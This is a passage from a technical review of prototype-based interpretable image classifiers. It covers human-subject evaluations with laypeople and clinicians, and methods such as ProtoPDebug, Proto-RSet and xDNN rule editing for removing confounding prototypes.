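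At the end, participants stated how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average was 6.2 percentage points for identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. These margins exceed the zero to three points that prototype networks usually lose on photographs. But the question was hypothetical, the averages cover all four methods, and Grad-CAM does not reduce accuracy.

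HIVE cannot show that any explanation improved people's decisions, because every group was given one. The species names were hidden, so a group without explanations would have had no basis for a decision. Each method also explained a different network through its own display, so the scores reflect the model and the display design as well as the type of explanation. The participants weren't birdwatchers, who might have used the same pictures better.

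### A second design

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to HIVE. It tested only two prototype networks, both on the same dataset. It asked for graded ratings, which people use inconsistently when the grades are undefined. It showed prototypes in ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can be misleadingly broad. It also separated the prototypes by class and hid their scores, whereas the model weighs all of them together.

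In their own experiments, the team replaced ratings with choices. Online workers who had passed a qualification test compared pairs of pictures and could also answer "both" or "none". The team also replaced the rectangle with an outline around the strongest part of the heat map. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and seven groups of cats and dogs from ImageNet. The six included two variants of ProtoPNet not yet described. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and SPARROW adds loss terms to make prototypes narrow and distinct.

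In the first experiment, participants judged whether a prototype showed a relevant and identifying part of the subject. In the second, they judged whether a prototype and its matching patch showed the same thing. In the third, they saw the ten strongest matches for a photograph, each with its relative score and a number identifying the prototype's class, and guessed which class the model had chosen.

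| Network | Prototypes people accepted | Matches people accepted | Model's choices people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The first two columns show a consistent pattern in which people often found the prototypes sensible but rejected most of the matches. The pattern is clearest for ProtoTree, where people accepted almost nine in ten prototypes but only about a third of the matches. The percentages may be too low, because the instructions asked people for the closer of two pairs before offering "both", so they could have passed over a fair match shown beside a better one.

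The high scores in the third column are less impressive than they look, because a participant who sees the number 12 on seven of the ten prototypes can answer "12" without looking at any of the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's choice. Ten were enough for only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%. The test shows that people can count votes when there are few of them and each is for one class. ProtoPool probably scored poorly because its prototypes belong to several classes, and participants saw three class numbers for each prototype.

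Davoodi and colleagues also noticed that TesNet could reach about 88% accuracy on the seven ImageNet groups with a single prototype per class, although the matches then looked very unlike each other. The network classifies a photograph correctly whenever it is closer to the right prototype than to the other six, whether or not a person would see the resemblance. The study included no post-hoc explanation of a classifier for comparison, and it did not ask participants to catch mistakes.

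### Tests with clinicians

Medicine offers a better test, because the users know the subject and have a real decision to make. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a prototype network helps people classify electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG specialists, sorted 100 recordings into six patterns, including seizure. They did this twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without, in random order.

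Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the network's help, and all eight participants improved. The network showed them a bar chart of its predictions and a similar recording from its stored prototypes. They always saw the two together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and the gain could come entirely from the predictions. Barnett and colleagues had also selected recordings on which experts largely agreed, and a network trained on experts' labels is likely to do well on those.

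*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of seeing a model's estimates from the effect of seeing its prototypes. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head, in three stages at least a day apart. They first worked alone, then saw the estimates of an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally saw the estimates with the prototypes behind them. The team had pruned the network so that the four prototypes shown accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average.

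The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the predictions. Adding the prototypes lowered it to 14.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published test treats the two stages as if different people had taken part, which makes a small effect harder to detect. But the paper also lists each clinician's change, and analyzing those changes leads to a similar result. The average improvement was 1.4 days, with a 95% range from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because everyone went through the stages in the same order.

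The effect also varied widely between clinicians. Six became more accurate with the prototypes, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. One clinician complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, so seeing similar pictures may not fit how they think.

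The prototypes didn't noticeably change how far people followed the model either. Clinicians gave an estimate within the model's range for 70% of images without prototypes and 73% with them. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better to accept its answer every time. They needed an explanation to help them recognise the exceptions, where their own estimate was better. Nicolson and colleagues counted how often people moved towards the model when it was more accurate than they were, or didn't when it was less accurate. That share was 65.8% without prototypes and 69.2% with them, again a difference that chance could explain.

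A study of six radiologists suggests that seeing a model's reasoning can make it harder for doctors to identify its wrong predictions. The radiologists diagnosed nodules in lung scans with the help of Proto-Caps, a network that scores features such as the sharpness of a nodule's edge before making its prediction, and shows a prototype for each feature. For each case they saw the prediction alone, the prediction with feature scores, or the prediction with scores and prototypes. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2026), which introduces a newer prototype model for detecting signs of epilepsy, starts from the opposite premise, that doctors must see a model's reasoning to identify its wrong predictions.

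According to Gallée's (2025) summary of the results in *Proto-Caps*, the explanations raised diagnostic accuracy when the model was right and made a wrong diagnosis more likely when the model was wrong. The radiologists said that the explanations matched their own criteria, which may be why they were persuasive in both cases. Gallée suggests using the system mainly in development and testing, and in the clinic only to alert radiologists to cases they may have missed.

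With six to ten participants each, these studies could easily miss a modest benefit. Still, the only one that measured the contribution of ProtoPNet-style prototypes separately found that most of the effect came from the predictions.

### Forbidding a prototype

Unlike doctors, developers have time to look through the whole set of prototypes, and one bad prototype may reveal a fault that affects thousands of predictions. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure based on this, called ProtoPDebug, for dealing with confounds. These are features, such as a watermark, that appear with a class in the training pictures but have nothing to do with it.

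1. For each prototype, the software shows the user the five or ten training images that match it best.
2. If a match looks like a confound, the software cuts out that region and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, for one class or for all. The user can also mark good matches as worth keeping.
3. The whole network, backbone included, trains further with two additional costs.
4. The user inspects the new prototypes, and the loop continues until none shows a confound.

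The additional costs use the ordinary similarity score s between a prototype p and a patch:

forgetting cost = average over classes of the highest s(p, forbidden patch)

remembering cost = −(average over classes of the lowest s(p, patch to keep))

The first loss term finds the prototype of a class that is most similar to a forbidden patch and pushes it away from that patch. This term stays active during later training, so the network can't learn the same confound again. The second term pulls the class's prototypes towards the good patches.

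Bontempelli and colleagues first added coloured squares to the training photographs of three of five bird species. Given one forbidden example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well on clean test photographs as a ProtoPNet trained without the squares. They compared it with IAIA-BL, which comes from a prototype network for mammograms and penalises prototypes for responding to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. IAIA-BL did worse than ProtoPDebug even when every training image was marked. Unlike these markings, which each apply to a single image, a forbidden example applies wherever the same square appears.

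Natural backgrounds took more work to correct. For five bird species whose backgrounds had misled ProtoPNet, the first prototypes showed branches and sky. After the user forbade the branches for one species, the network relied on a chain instead, and the user had to forbid that too. Two rounds of correction were enough, and they raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.62. The share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from about 68% to 88%.

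The hardest test used chest X-rays in which annotations and traces of the imaging process revealed which patients had COVID-19. On X-rays from other sources, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. This is a large improvement, but if the score refers to the infected cases, labelling every test image positive would have scored 0.51.

A later version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* reports that laypeople in an online experiment found this kind of feedback simple to give and that it worked. But users must recognise the confound, and, as in the traffic-sign experiment, some prototypes may encode it without showing it in their pictures. ProtoPDebug partly guards against this because its forgetting loss applies to all of a class's prototypes, including those whose pictures don't show the confound. Someone must still find at least one clear example first. Elhadri and colleagues add that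 a prototype which stands for several things at once is hard to accept or reject. Cutting out patches also doesn't help when the confound is compression traces.

### Choosing among equally good models

Further training takes time, and its result is uncertain. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* proposes Proto-RSet, which prepares many models in advance and lets the user choose. A Rashomon set contains all models that perform almost equally well on the same data. Computing this set for a whole ProtoPNet would be impossible, so Proto-RSet keeps the backbone and prototypes of one trained network and varies only the last layer. It also lets each prototype count only towards its own class, which reduces the number of weights in that layer from 400,000 to 2,000 for CUB.

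Let w* be the best set of weights. Near it, the loss is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is a table of second derivatives that records how steeply the loss rises in each direction. All the weights with a loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around w*. Removing prototype j means keeping only the slice of the ellipsoid in which its weight is zero. If the slice is empty, no acceptable model can do without the prototype, and the software tells the user so.

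Suppose two prototypes both show a wing and both have a weight of 1. Their entries in H are 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, because they carry nearly the same evidence. Setting only the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5, but also raising the second weight to 1.9 reduces that increase to 0.095. With a limit of 0.2 on the increase, Proto-RSet would remove the first prototype and adjust the second weight. If the off-diagonal entries were zero, adjusting the second weight could not compensate for losing the first prototype, so Proto-RSet would not allow the removal.

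The team tested this with 31 online workers and a network trained on CUB with a coloured square in every training photograph of 100 species. The workers had to remove each prototype that focused entirely on a square. They removed 81 on average and took 34 minutes, most of it spent looking at pictures. The researchers then applied the same removals by other methods:

| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy |
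|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 points |
| Set to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |

ProtoPDebug's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so some of its models did much worse than its average. Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy almost as well as Proto-RSet did, but it only penalised the unwanted weights, and some of them returned. In a separate test on randomly chosen prototypes, deleting them outright and refitting the remaining weights also preserved accuracy. Proto-RSet's main advantages are therefore that it takes a few seconds per removal and warns when a removal would harm the model.

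These accuracy figures don't show that the corrected networks had stopped using the squares. Proto-RSet doesn't change the backbone, and the remaining prototypes may still respond to the squares even if their pictures don't reveal this. Its guarantee also concerns the training data, where the squares do predict the species. If a network depends heavily on a confound, models that don't use it will have high training loss and may fall outside the set.

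Removing a prototype that looks wrong can make a model much less accurate, as a case with skin lesions shows. The researchers, who were not skin specialists, judged that 10 of a network's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet let them remove nine, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%, but it blocked the tenth removal and warned that accuracy would suffer. When they forced the removal, accuracy dropped to 57.9%. The network therefore still relies on a prototype that seemed unrelated to the disease, and a user who wants to get rid of it without this loss needs a different network.

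### Editing xDNN's rules

xDNN needs no such machinery. To delete a prototype, a user removes its entry from the class's rule. To add one, the user runs a photograph through the frozen VGG-16 once and stores its features under the right class. Neither step involves training.

If all prototypes share a common scale, the effect is also easy to predict. Deleting a prototype can change the label only of images for which it was the nearest, and each of those images takes the label of its next nearest prototype. In the example with one feature, class A had prototypes at 0.50, 0.5825, 0.60 and 0.90, and class B had one at 0.75. Images above 0.825 belonged to A because of the prototype at 0.90. If that prototype turns out to be a mislabelled picture and the user deletes it, all images above 0.675 belong to B. If the user then adds a correct class A photograph at 0.85, images above 0.80 change to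 A and no other label changes. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, deleting a prototype shifts its class's score for almost every photograph.

When editing an xDNN model, the user should leave the scale σ unchanged, because recalculating it from the edited class could change labels elsewhere if the classes have separate scales. The user should also remove any deleted picture from the training folder, or retraining may select it again. The xDNN experiments on road scenes, everyday objects and lung scans measured accuracy but not the effect of such edits, so they provide no figures comparable to those for ProtoPDebug and Proto-RSet.

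Editing the rules works best for a fault in one stored picture, such as a wrong label. It works less well for a confound in the features. If VGG-16 places X-rays from the same hospital close together, deleting one prototype changes little, because nearby prototypes from that hospital will classify the next case the same way.
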